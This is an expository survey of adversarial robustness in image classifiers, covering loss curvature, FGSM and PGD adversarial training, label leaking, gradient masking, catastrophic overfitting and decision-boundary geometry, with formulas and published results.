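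Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented their result as the opposite, since the more robust network had the more linear loss. But linearity alone doesn't determine robustness. No attack can change a constant function, while a steep linear function is easy to attack, and both are perfectly linear. To resist small perturbations, a network needs a loss that has a small slope at the image and does not become steep nearby.

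Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved how the two quantities combine, assuming that a quadratic function approximates the loss well. Let c be how much the loss must rise before the label changes, ‖g‖ the ℓ2 norm of the gradient, and ν the greatest curvature. When the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the shortest successful perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of

$$r=\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

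In other cases, this is a lower bound. If ν is zero, the distance is simply c/‖g‖. For c = 1, the formula gives:

| Slope ‖g‖ | Curvature ν | Distance to an adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.59 |

Halving the slope doubles the distance when the loss is linear, but increases it by less than a fifth when the curvature is 4. A defence that flattens the loss only at the image therefore gains little if the loss bends upwards just beyond it.

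However, the loss can curve even when the network is linear. In the 784-pixel linear classifier example, the attack lowers the score from 2 to −1.92. This raises the loss by 1.93, about four times the 0.47 predicted from the gradient at the original image. The score is exactly linear, so all the curvature comes from the logarithm in the loss. Some of the loss curvature in a deep network has the same source, and that part isn't evidence against the claim that the network's scores are nearly linear.

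The same effect ties small curvature to a small slope. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere within the budget:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left|J(x+\delta)-J(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x J(x)\right| .$$

It follows directly that no permitted perturbation can change the loss by more than |δ·∇ₓJ| + γ. By itself, a small γ does not guarantee robustness, since a steep straight line has γ = 0. But for the usual softmax loss, they proved that

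$$|\delta\cdot\nabla_x J(x)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\,(\gamma+e)},$$

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. If a small perturbation can change the loss of a correctly classified image, it must change the scores, and the logarithm then makes the loss curve. A loss that barely curves therefore can't be steep either.

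Suppose p = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and e is small enough to ignore. The slope term is at most 0.47, so the loss can rise by at most 0.57, from 0.11 to 0.68. The correct label keeps a probability of at least 0.51, so no permitted perturbation changes the answer. With γ = 10, the bound is too loose to rule out a change.

These values of γ are close to what Qin and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 training images at ε = 8/255. They trained wide residual networks on PGD examples with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. With one or two steps, γ was around 10 and the networks had 0% accuracy under their strongest attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%. Training on one-step attacks can end in catastrophic overfitting, where a network resists those attacks but not stronger ones. The loss becomes highly nonlinear in such a case, which is why γ is high.

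### Training for low curvature

Adversarial training changes many things about a network, so low curvature might only accompany robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by penalising curvature directly, without training on adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, adds the term

$$\|\nabla_x J(x+hz)-\nabla_x J(x)\|_2^2$$

to the training loss, where z points in the FGSM direction. After 20 epochs (passes through the training images) with this penalty, a ResNet-18 that had started with 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 reached 36.3%. Adversarial training gave 43.7%. Longer PGD runs and an attack that doesn't use gradients found little more to exploit in a larger CURE network, so masked gradients are an unlikely explanation.

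Qin and colleagues built a training penalty from γ and the slope term |δ·∇ₓJ|, using the perturbation at which the linear approximation is least accurate. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a large residual network trained with the penalty kept 52.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, against 49.8% after PGD training. On the first 1,000 ImageNet test images at ε = 4/255, accuracy under attack was 47.0% with the penalty and 39.7% with PGD training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware. The advantage disappeared at ε = 16/255, where both methods left about 6% accuracy under attack, and clean accuracy was 51.2% with the penalty against 64.1% with PGD training.

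A smaller test in the same paper gives more direct evidence about what causes robustness. Qin and colleagues penalised only γ and used two gradient steps to find the worst perturbation. Accuracy under their strongest attack was 44.5%, compared with 0% for PGD training with two steps. Reducing nonlinearity is therefore enough to produce most of the robustness that adversarial training provides. By their theorem, doing so also reduces the slope, so neither this test nor CURE separates the effects of slope and curvature.

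Later penalties use the same idea with less computation or a different aim. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the error of the linear approximation in order to prevent catastrophic overfitting. ELLE, a 2024 method that *SORA* (2026) describes, does without the input gradient in its penalty. It picks two random points a and b within the budget and a random point c on the line between them, a fraction α of the way from a to b. The penalty is

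$$\left|J(c)-(1-\alpha)J(a)-\alpha J(b)\right|^2 ,$$

which is zero if the loss is linear between a and b. It takes only three forward passes, but it samples random directions, whereas the loss tends to curve most near the gradient direction.

All these methods estimate curvature at sampled points, so they could miss a sharp bend elsewhere. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network from bounds on its layers. The bound can certify a radius around an image within which no perturbation changes the network's answer. Training can also penalise the bound.

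### Measurements from 2026

The boundary between two classes lies where their scores are equal, so its shape doesn't depend on the logarithm in the loss. If vulnerability is also associated with curved boundaries, the curvature must come at least partly from the network. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports this association and new evidence that adversarial training makes the boundaries more linear. It leaves large-scale tests across architectures, particularly those with ReLUs, to future work.

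Using less curved activation functions has a less consistent effect. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as adversarial training continues. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that too little curvature also hurts, and that results were best when an activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. It attributes the harm from high curvature to how the loss curves as the weights change, which is different from how it curves as the pixels change.

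Durgule's small Fashion-MNIST networks seem at first to contradict the link between linearity and robustness. At the first step of an attack, the gradient changed direction much more in the network trained with ε = 0.2 than in the one trained with ε = 0.1. Yet under PGD at ε = 0.2, the first network kept 68.2% accuracy and the second only 8.4%.

The cosine measures only the gradient's direction, and the same change turns a short gradient more than a long one. If a step adds a perpendicular component of 0.3 to a gradient of length 1, the gradient turns by 17°. The same change turns a gradient of length 0.1 by 72°, although the loss curves equally in both cases. Durgule suggests that training with the larger budget had flattened the loss, which would make its gradients short and their directions unstable.

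## Training on fast gradient examples

Szegedy and colleagues had trained networks on adversarial examples in 2013, but every example took a separate L-BFGS optimisation. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, so a network can train on new examples at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version:

$$\tilde J(\theta,x,y)=\tfrac12\,J(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12\,J\big(\theta,\;x+\varepsilon\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)),\;y\big).$$

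"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" weights the losses on clean and adversarial examples equally. This was a first guess, and it worked well enough that no other weighting was tried. Each training step computes the perturbation from the network's current parameters, then updates the parameters as if the perturbation were fixed. The adversarial examples therefore change as the network does, but the update doesn't account for how the attacker will respond to it.

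### The exact case

For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly, so the adversarial half of the objective has a closed form. The attack lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, and the loss becomes

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big).$$

(The 2014 paper prints y outside the whole bracket, which is right only when y = 1.)

This looks like an ℓ1 weight penalty, a common training aid that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss to keep the weights small. The difference is that here ‖w‖₁ is inside the logarithm. In the earlier 784-pixel example, ε‖w‖₁ is 3.92, which gives these losses for two images:

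| Margin on the clean image | Clean loss | Loss under attack | Clean loss plus ε‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 2.06 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.002 | 3.92 |

Once the margin is much larger than 3.92, the attack can't change the answer and adversarial training stops shrinking the weights, while the weight penalty keeps shrinking them as strongly as before. If the model can't reach large margins, adversarial training only makes it fit the data worse.

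With more than two classes, a weight penalty is even more pessimistic, because it treats each class's score as if the attacker could perturb it separately. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this effect in maxout networks on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept training error above 5%. With smaller coefficients, the network trained successfully but its test accuracy didn't improve.

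### Better digits and fewer fooled networks

Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on clean MNIST test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. The larger network overfitted slightly with ordinary training and had an error of 1.14%. Five runs with adversarial training averaged 0.782%, with four at 0.77% and one at 0.83%. That average was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, though it was not statistically different from an earlier 0.79%.

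The effect on attacked digits was much larger. At ε = 0.25, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%.

Training with random noise of the same size didn't help. A network trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, and one trained with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε had 90.4%. Since random changes mostly cancel out, noisy training images are hardly more difficult than clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as searching the noisy images for hard ones.

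These robustness figures all come from FGSM, the attack used in training, so they may be too optimistic.

### A penalty on the slope

To first order, FGSM raises the loss by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Substituting this into the 2014 objective gives

$$\tilde J\approx J(\theta,x,y)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\|_1 .$$

For small ε, training on FGSM examples is nearly the same as ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Training with this penalty directly would require double backpropagation, which differentiates the input gradient again with respect to the weights. FGSM training has about the same effect but needs only ordinary gradients.

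This agrees with the CIFAR-10 tests by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in which the average gradient size predicted vulnerability to small attacks whichever defence they used. But the penalty controls the slope only at the image itself, so when larger perturbations are allowed, the network can lower its training loss by making FGSM inaccurate instead of by becoming robust.

### Labels hidden in the perturbation

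Kurakin and colleagues found a sign of trouble when they trained an Inception v3 network on FGSM examples from ImageNet. Attacking images with FGSM at ε = 8 (on the 0-to-255 scale) raised the network's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7%.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation carries information about that label, in a form simple and predictable enough for the network to learn to recognise. The effect disappeared when they used iterated attacks, whose perturbations vary more, or one-step attacks that don't use the true label. When they trained and tested on steps towards the least likely class, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones.

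Label leaking also occurred in the adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014, but too rarely to be noticed. At ε = 0.3, the network classified 79 of the 10,000 attacked test digits correctly only because the attack had used the true label.

Kurakin and colleagues recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction for testing, but this is a poor choice for training. A network trained this way had 40.9% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8, compared with 37.9% for one with no adversarial training. Training on steps towards the least likely class gave 76.2%, and steps towards a random class gave 76.5%.

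Unlike on MNIST, adversarial training on ImageNet lowered clean accuracy, though by less than one percentage point. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps when a network overfits a small dataset but hurts when the network already struggles to fit a large one. They also found that training with a fixed ε gave robustness only at that ε, so they drew a new value for each image.

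Avoiding the true label stopped the label leaking, but the network trained on steps towards the least likely class still failed under iterated attacks.

### A misleading slope

Suppose an attacker can change a single pixel by up to 0.1, and that the loss depends on the change δ in three straight pieces:

| Change δ | Loss at the start of the piece | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to −0.01 | 2.79 | 0.09 |
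| −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

At the original image, δ is 0, the loss is 0.10 and the slope is 1, so FGSM raises the pixel by 0.1. This lowers the loss to 0.05. Lowering the pixel by 0.1 would have raised the loss to 2.79 and reduced the probability of the correct class to 6%. FGSM training uses only the losses of 0.10 and 0.05 on this image, so it corrects almost nothing.

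An iterated attack that starts from the original image does no better if its steps are 0.02. It moves up to δ = 0.02, where the slope has the opposite sign, then moves back to 0 and repeats this forever. A random start fixes the problem. With two classes, the network makes a mistake when the loss exceeds 0.69, which happens when δ is below −0.03. One full step from a random point in the permitted range ends below −0.03 for three quarters of the starting points.

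Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, argued that one-step training leads networks into this kind of gradient masking. The one-step objective has at least two very different kinds of minimum, both with a low training loss. Either no permitted perturbation causes a high loss, or such perturbations exist but the linear approximation doesn't find them.

They tested the idea on Kurakin and colleagues' network. On 1,000 images, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterated attack found in a normally trained Inception v3, but only 7% in the adversarially trained one. The average cosine between the one-step and iterated perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02 with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network also had larger input gradients, averaging 0.17 against 0.10. The loss around the images was therefore sharply curved rather than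 flat.

The clearest sign of masking came from attacking a network with another network's gradients. The error rates below are for one step towards the least likely class at ε = 16/256:

| Network under attack | Using its own gradients | Using an undefended Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, usual training | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
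| Inception ResNet v2, usual training | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

An attacker who can see the weights has an advantage against the normally trained networks, but against the adversarially trained ones he does better using the gradients of an unrelated network. The damaging directions still exist, but the adversarially trained networks' own gradients no longer point to them. The effect was smaller in the 2014 maxout network, which had an error rate of 17.9% on its own FGSM examples and 19.6% on those made for its normally trained counterpart.

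Adversarial training had also made the attack produce weaker examples. Undefended networks classified examples made from the adversarially trained networks more accurately than examples made from normally trained ones, so overfitting to one attack's perturbations is not a full explanation.

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was to also train on examples made on other networks, whose weights stay fixed, because the network in training can't weaken those. A network trained this way won the first round of a NIPS 2017 contest for defences, in which the attackers could not see its weights. The method did not defend against attackers who could see the weights, and Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD reliably finds adversarial examples for such networks.

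### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues started from the quantity a defender actually wants to be small, the average loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner problem of finding the permitted perturbation that maximizes the loss, and training solves the outer problem of choosing weights that minimize that maximum. FGSM training replaces the inner maximum with a linear estimate. If the true maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on it. A small estimate doesn't guarantee this, because the true maximum may be larger.

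Their method runs PGD on every training image, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images alone. Danskin's theorem justifies treating the perturbation as fixed in that step. At the worst perturbation, small permitted shifts can't raise the loss further, so a slight change in the weights changes the maximum loss only by changing the loss at that perturbation. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. ReLU networks don't have a smooth loss and PGD isn't guaranteed to find the exact maximum, but the loss under attack still fell steadily during training.

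For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, they used seven steps of size 2 from a random start. Their wide residual network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same network after ordinary training. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was the 45.8% reported earlier. The method also needs large networks. A small MNIST network that could learn the digits under ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained on PGD examples. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that capacity may also explain why they gained nothing from iterated examples on ImageNet.

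The main drawback is the extra computation. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image per epoch. FGSM training computes two, one for the pixels and one for the weights. PGD training with N steps computes N + 1, so with seven steps it takes eight times as much computation as ordinary training and four times as much as FGSM training.

### One step again

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that one-step training could work after all. They trained on FGSM with a random start, a step of size 1.25ε and clipping to the permitted range. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, they tested each network with 50 steps of PGD and ten random restarts:

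| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues' one-step training reached 45% accuracy under PGD in six minutes, while Mądry and colleagues' original training took more than 80 hours. Most of the speedup came from a learning rate that rises and then falls, which needs far fewer epochs, and from half-precision arithmetic. With the same improvements, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training a little under three times as fast. Given more time, PGD training produced clearly more robust networks.

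Masked gradients had made earlier networks look more robust than they were, so a good result under PGD could have been misleading too. Wong and colleagues therefore trained small MNIST networks and checked them with an exact verification method, which doesn't depend on gradients. They proved that the network trained with one step from a random start was robust on 96.8% of test digits at ε = 0.1, compared with 96.7% for PGD training. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness, at least in a small network on an easy task.

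### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table are cases of catastrophic overfitting, a term Wong and colleagues introduced. Training goes well for many epochs, and then accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses, often to zero. Stopping just before the collapse preserves some robustness. For FGSM from the original image, this gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training had ended early.

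Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point within the perturbation budget, fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the loss had been so close to linear that PGD never produced a loss more than 1.05 times that produced by FGSM.

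Wong and colleagues had guessed that a random start helps by varying the examples. Without one, FGSM changes every pixel by exactly ε, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this guess by running PGD training with every pixel changed by the full ε. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the changes don't need to vary in size.

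They argued that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. For a step of size α, the root-mean-square change per pixel is

$$\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}} .$$

With α = 1.25ε and ε = 8/255, the average perturbation size is about 7/255, and the linear approximation is more accurate over this shorter distance. With α = 2ε, the perturbation size is the full 8/255, the same as for FGSM, and Wong and colleagues' random start failed at this setting. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as FGSM with one, reaching 45.35% accuracy against 45.60%, with early stopping in both cases.

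If this is the reason, a random start only moves the problem to larger budgets. In their experiments it raised the largest safe budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero again. Even two-step PGD training collapsed at large enough budgets.

However, the length of the perturbation can't fully explain collapse. *SORA* describes a 2022 method that uses larger noise and leaves out the clipping. Adding independent noise to a full step makes the perturbation longer on average, which should make a collapse more likely by Andriushchenko and Flammarion's argument.

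### A single filter

The collapse can happen even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it at ε = 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which is small enough to inspect. One filter had turned into an edge detector, which subtracts neighbouring pixels from the one in the middle, and its weights had grown much larger than the other filters' weights. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

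A one-dimensional edge detector with weights −1, 2 and −1 shows how such a filter can amplify noise. On three equal pixels, its output is zero. If noise changes the pixels by −0.03, 0.03 and −0.03, the output becomes 0.12, four times the change in any pixel. The average of the three pixels would change by only 0.01. In the trained network, most ReLUs after the edge detector were off for clean images, and a little noise switched nearly half of them on. The gradient at the clean image is then a poor predictor of the gradient a short distance away.

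For deep networks, they couldn't find particular filters to blame, so they penalised poor alignment directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a multiple of

$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)$$

to the training loss, where η is random noise within the budget. Unlike the curvature penalties in the previous section, it depends only on the directions of the gradients. FGSM training with GradAlign didn't collapse on CIFAR-10 even at ε = 32/255, and a separate run of 200 epochs also held. But differentiating the gradients makes training about three times as slow as plain FGSM training. Counted in gradients, that is roughly the cost of PGD training with five steps, which uses up most of the saving.

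The results on ImageNet were less clear. FGSM training didn't collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent. At 6/255, FGSM training with a random start collapsed after three epochs but plain FGSM training did not, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds.

### What causes the collapse

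Collapsed networks have low gradient alignment, but this doesn't explain why training collapses. Several recent papers look for an earlier sign or a deeper cause. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies "abnormal" adversarial examples, training images whose loss falls under an attack meant to raise it. The one-pixel example above is one of these. A few appear before the collapse, when the network is only slightly distorted, and penalising them prevented the collapse with little extra computation.

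Another explanation builds on the idea behind label leaking. According to *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), the training perturbation acts as a trigger, like the secret pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer in a backdoor attack. That would explain why accuracy under FGSM rises sharply during the collapse. One remedy listed in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast training methods, fits this explanation because it removes label information during training. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share. It compares networks before and after the collapse, so the forgetting could be either a cause or a result.

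Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, retrained a ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10 and saved its weights every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. Between two successive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy dropped, a warning too brief to show up in a log kept once per epoch.

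Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5% along this path, but the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. He concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

This better explains why training doesn't repair the damage than why the drift starts. It is also hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's measurements. If accuracy under the training attack doubles during the collapse, the loss on those examples should fall substantially. The difference may come from the setup. Pan recomputed each network's normalisation statistics before testing it and reports that the effect disappears without this step.

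His remedy is to check accuracy under PGD after each epoch and reset the weights to their running average if it has dropped too far. This doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts with the weights. Pan combined it with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the scores for clean and attacked images. That method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none with them. With resets, it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that RobustBench uses.

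A faster remedy does nearly as well. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) adapts the norm that shapes the training step instead of adding noise. Under a norm below ℓ∞, pixels with small gradients change less, so the step is shorter for the same largest change. The method prevented collapse in every configuration tested at ε = 8/255 and took 1.02 times as long as FGSM training. With a noisy start and a consistency term added, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan's method needs three forward passes per step, but on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, it used about half as much computation as the multi-step method he compared it with. Its accuracy there was 27.15%, a quarter of a percentage point higher than the multi-step method's.

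## Decision boundaries that lie close to the data

After ordinary training, almost every image lies close to a decision boundary, the surface on which two class scores are equal. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this to the network's near-linearity. Tanay and Griffin argued that the position of the boundary was responsible instead, citing a linear classifier that has no adversarial examples.

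### Half-black and half-white images

The images in their test are 100 × 100 pixels in greyscale. The left half is random noise in every image, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class separated new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero across the left half and nearly equal across the right half.

An attacker has to turn the right half of an image mid-grey to bring its score to zero, and a person would also place that image between the two classes. Going twice as far turns a black half white, which makes the image an ordinary member of the other class, so the classifier is right to change its answer. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker has to change each of the 5,000 pixels on the right by 0.5 to reach a score of zero. An MNIST digit has only 784 pixels, yet a change of 0.25 per pixel made logistic regression misclassify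 99% of the 3s and 7s. A linear response to many inputs is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples.

Tanay and Griffin admit that the task is very artificial. They object that the linear explanation doesn't predict which tasks will have adversarial examples, or what the perturbations will look like. The perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet was invisible and looked like noise, but the one that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is plainly visible. They think it looks like the average 3 minus the average 7, and disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues about this.

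### How a boundary can tilt

Images of real objects vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. A classifier's decision boundary has to separate the classes where there are images, but it also extends into the rest of the pixel space, where there are no training images to constrain it. Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data.

They measure the lean against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary crosses the line between the two averages at the midpoint, at a right angle. They count a linear classifier as free of adversarial examples only if reflecting each class in the boundary gives the other class. Only the nearest-centroid classifier can meet this condition, because the reflection has to carry one average onto the other. The SVM in the half-image test had learned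 exactly this classifier.

The deviation angle δ of a linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. If the average points of the two classes are 2a apart and the boundary passes through the midpoint between them, each average is a·cos δ from the boundary. This distance is greatest when δ is zero and falls to zero as δ approaches a right angle.

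Two dimensions are enough to show how a classifier can have a large deviation angle and still be accurate. Describe each image by a number u that separates the classes and a number z that hardly varies. A classifier whose weight vector makes an angle θ with the u axis computes the score

$$s=u\cos\theta+z\sin\theta .$$

If z is zero for every image, s always has the same sign as u, so tilting the boundary changes no labels. But tilting reduces the distance from an image to the boundary to |u| cos θ. When θ is close to a right angle, the attacker can flip the label with a small change to z, even though z contains no information about the images.

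If z varies slightly, tilting changes a few labels. Suppose u and z are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances 1 and v. Dividing z by √v makes the cloud of images round and changes the boundary's angle from θ to arctan(√v tan θ). In a round cloud, the share of images between two lines through the centre is proportional to the angle between the lines. Tilting the boundary from θ₁ to θ₂ therefore changes the labels of a share

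$$\frac1\pi\Big[\arctan(\sqrt v\tan\theta_2)-\arctan(\sqrt v\tan\theta_1)\Big]$$

of the images. Tanay and Griffin give the example of v = 10⁻⁶ and a tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle, which changes only 0.2% of the labels. The same tilt brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical image. Tilting it to 89° would bring it 57 times closer than at the start and change 1.8% of the labels.

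The cancellation described earlier for enlarged images works the same way. The weight on z adds almost nothing to the clean score, but the attacker can fully exploit it.

### Overfitting as the cause of tilting

This shows that tilting the boundary barely reduces accuracy, but it doesn't explain why training would tilt it. Tanay and Griffin suggest overfitting. They returned to the half-image test and replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below a 2.5% error rate. An SVM that tolerated some mistakes had a training error of 2.2% and a deviation angle of 0.032 of a right angle. An SVM that had to classify every training image correctly, including the noise, had a training error of 0% and a deviation angle of 0.97 of a right angle. Although this second SVM was still linear, barely visible perturbations that looked like noise now fooled it, much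 like those that fool GoogLeNet.

The same thing happened on MNIST 3s and 7s as they weakened the regularisation, the penalty that keeps an SVM's weights small. Over seven settings, the deviation angle rose from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle. By the cosine rule above, the boundary ended up about eight times closer to the class averages. Test error was lowest at a middle setting, so some tilt is useful. At the three weakest settings, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits vary little. This pattern fits Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 results, in which linear models with stronger weight decay took larger distortions to fool.

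Tanay and Griffin guessed that deep networks have a nonlinear version of the same problem and that better regularisation might fix it. Their only evidence was that the perturbations look similar. They also found that penalising large weights stops working once a classifier no longer operates on raw pixels. When they rescaled the pixels to equal variance and chose the penalty that gave the highest accuracy, test error was 1.2% but the deviation angle was 0.95 of a right angle. Rescaling magnifies pixels that hardly vary, so a small weight on the rescaled pixel corresponds to a large weight on the original one.

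### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, extend the picture to curved boundaries. They start from the common view that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. If the manifold were a flat sheet in a three-dimensional room, with images of cats and dogs scattered over it, they argue that the decision boundary would resemble a second sheet lying almost flat against the first, with shallow dimples that pass below the cats and above the dogs. One might have expected vertical walls between the two kinds of image instead.

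Training would produce this shape in two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, and training moves it only at the images the network gets wrong, down where it is above the manifold and up where it is below. Almost all of these pushes move it towards the manifold, so it soon lies close to the data. The dimples then form more slowly. A network that responds steeply to movement off the manifold needs only shallow dimples, which are easier to make, but its steep response also means that adversarial examples lie very close to each image, directly above or below it.

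Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a small network trained on points along a line in a square and on a plane in a cube. For CIFAR-10, they could only measure the average distance from the test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50. This distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as their model predicts. But it was already small before training, as the theorems on random networks predict, so the initial closeness doesn't depend on clinging.

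They also tested whether adversarial perturbations point off the manifold. They approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it, and split each PGD perturbation into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. In separate attacks, they confined the perturbation to the manifold:

| Dataset | Manifold dimensions | Length of perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | Same ratio for a random vector | Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance without the restriction |
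|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.68 | 7 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 5.59 | 4.89 | 6.23 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.5 | 6.48 | 5.70 |

The perturbations point mostly off the manifold, but so do random vectors, because most directions in pixel space are off it. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the attack favoured off-manifold directions more than expected by chance.

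The last column doesn't require dimples either. If the score is linear near an image, an attacker confined to the manifold can use only the part of the gradient that lies along it. The shortest successful perturbation is then longer by a factor equal to the length of the whole gradient divided by the length of that part. The third column gives this ratio for an attack that follows the gradient, and it agrees with the last column to within about 12%. A nearly linear score whose gradient is largely unrelated to the manifold would give much the same measurements.

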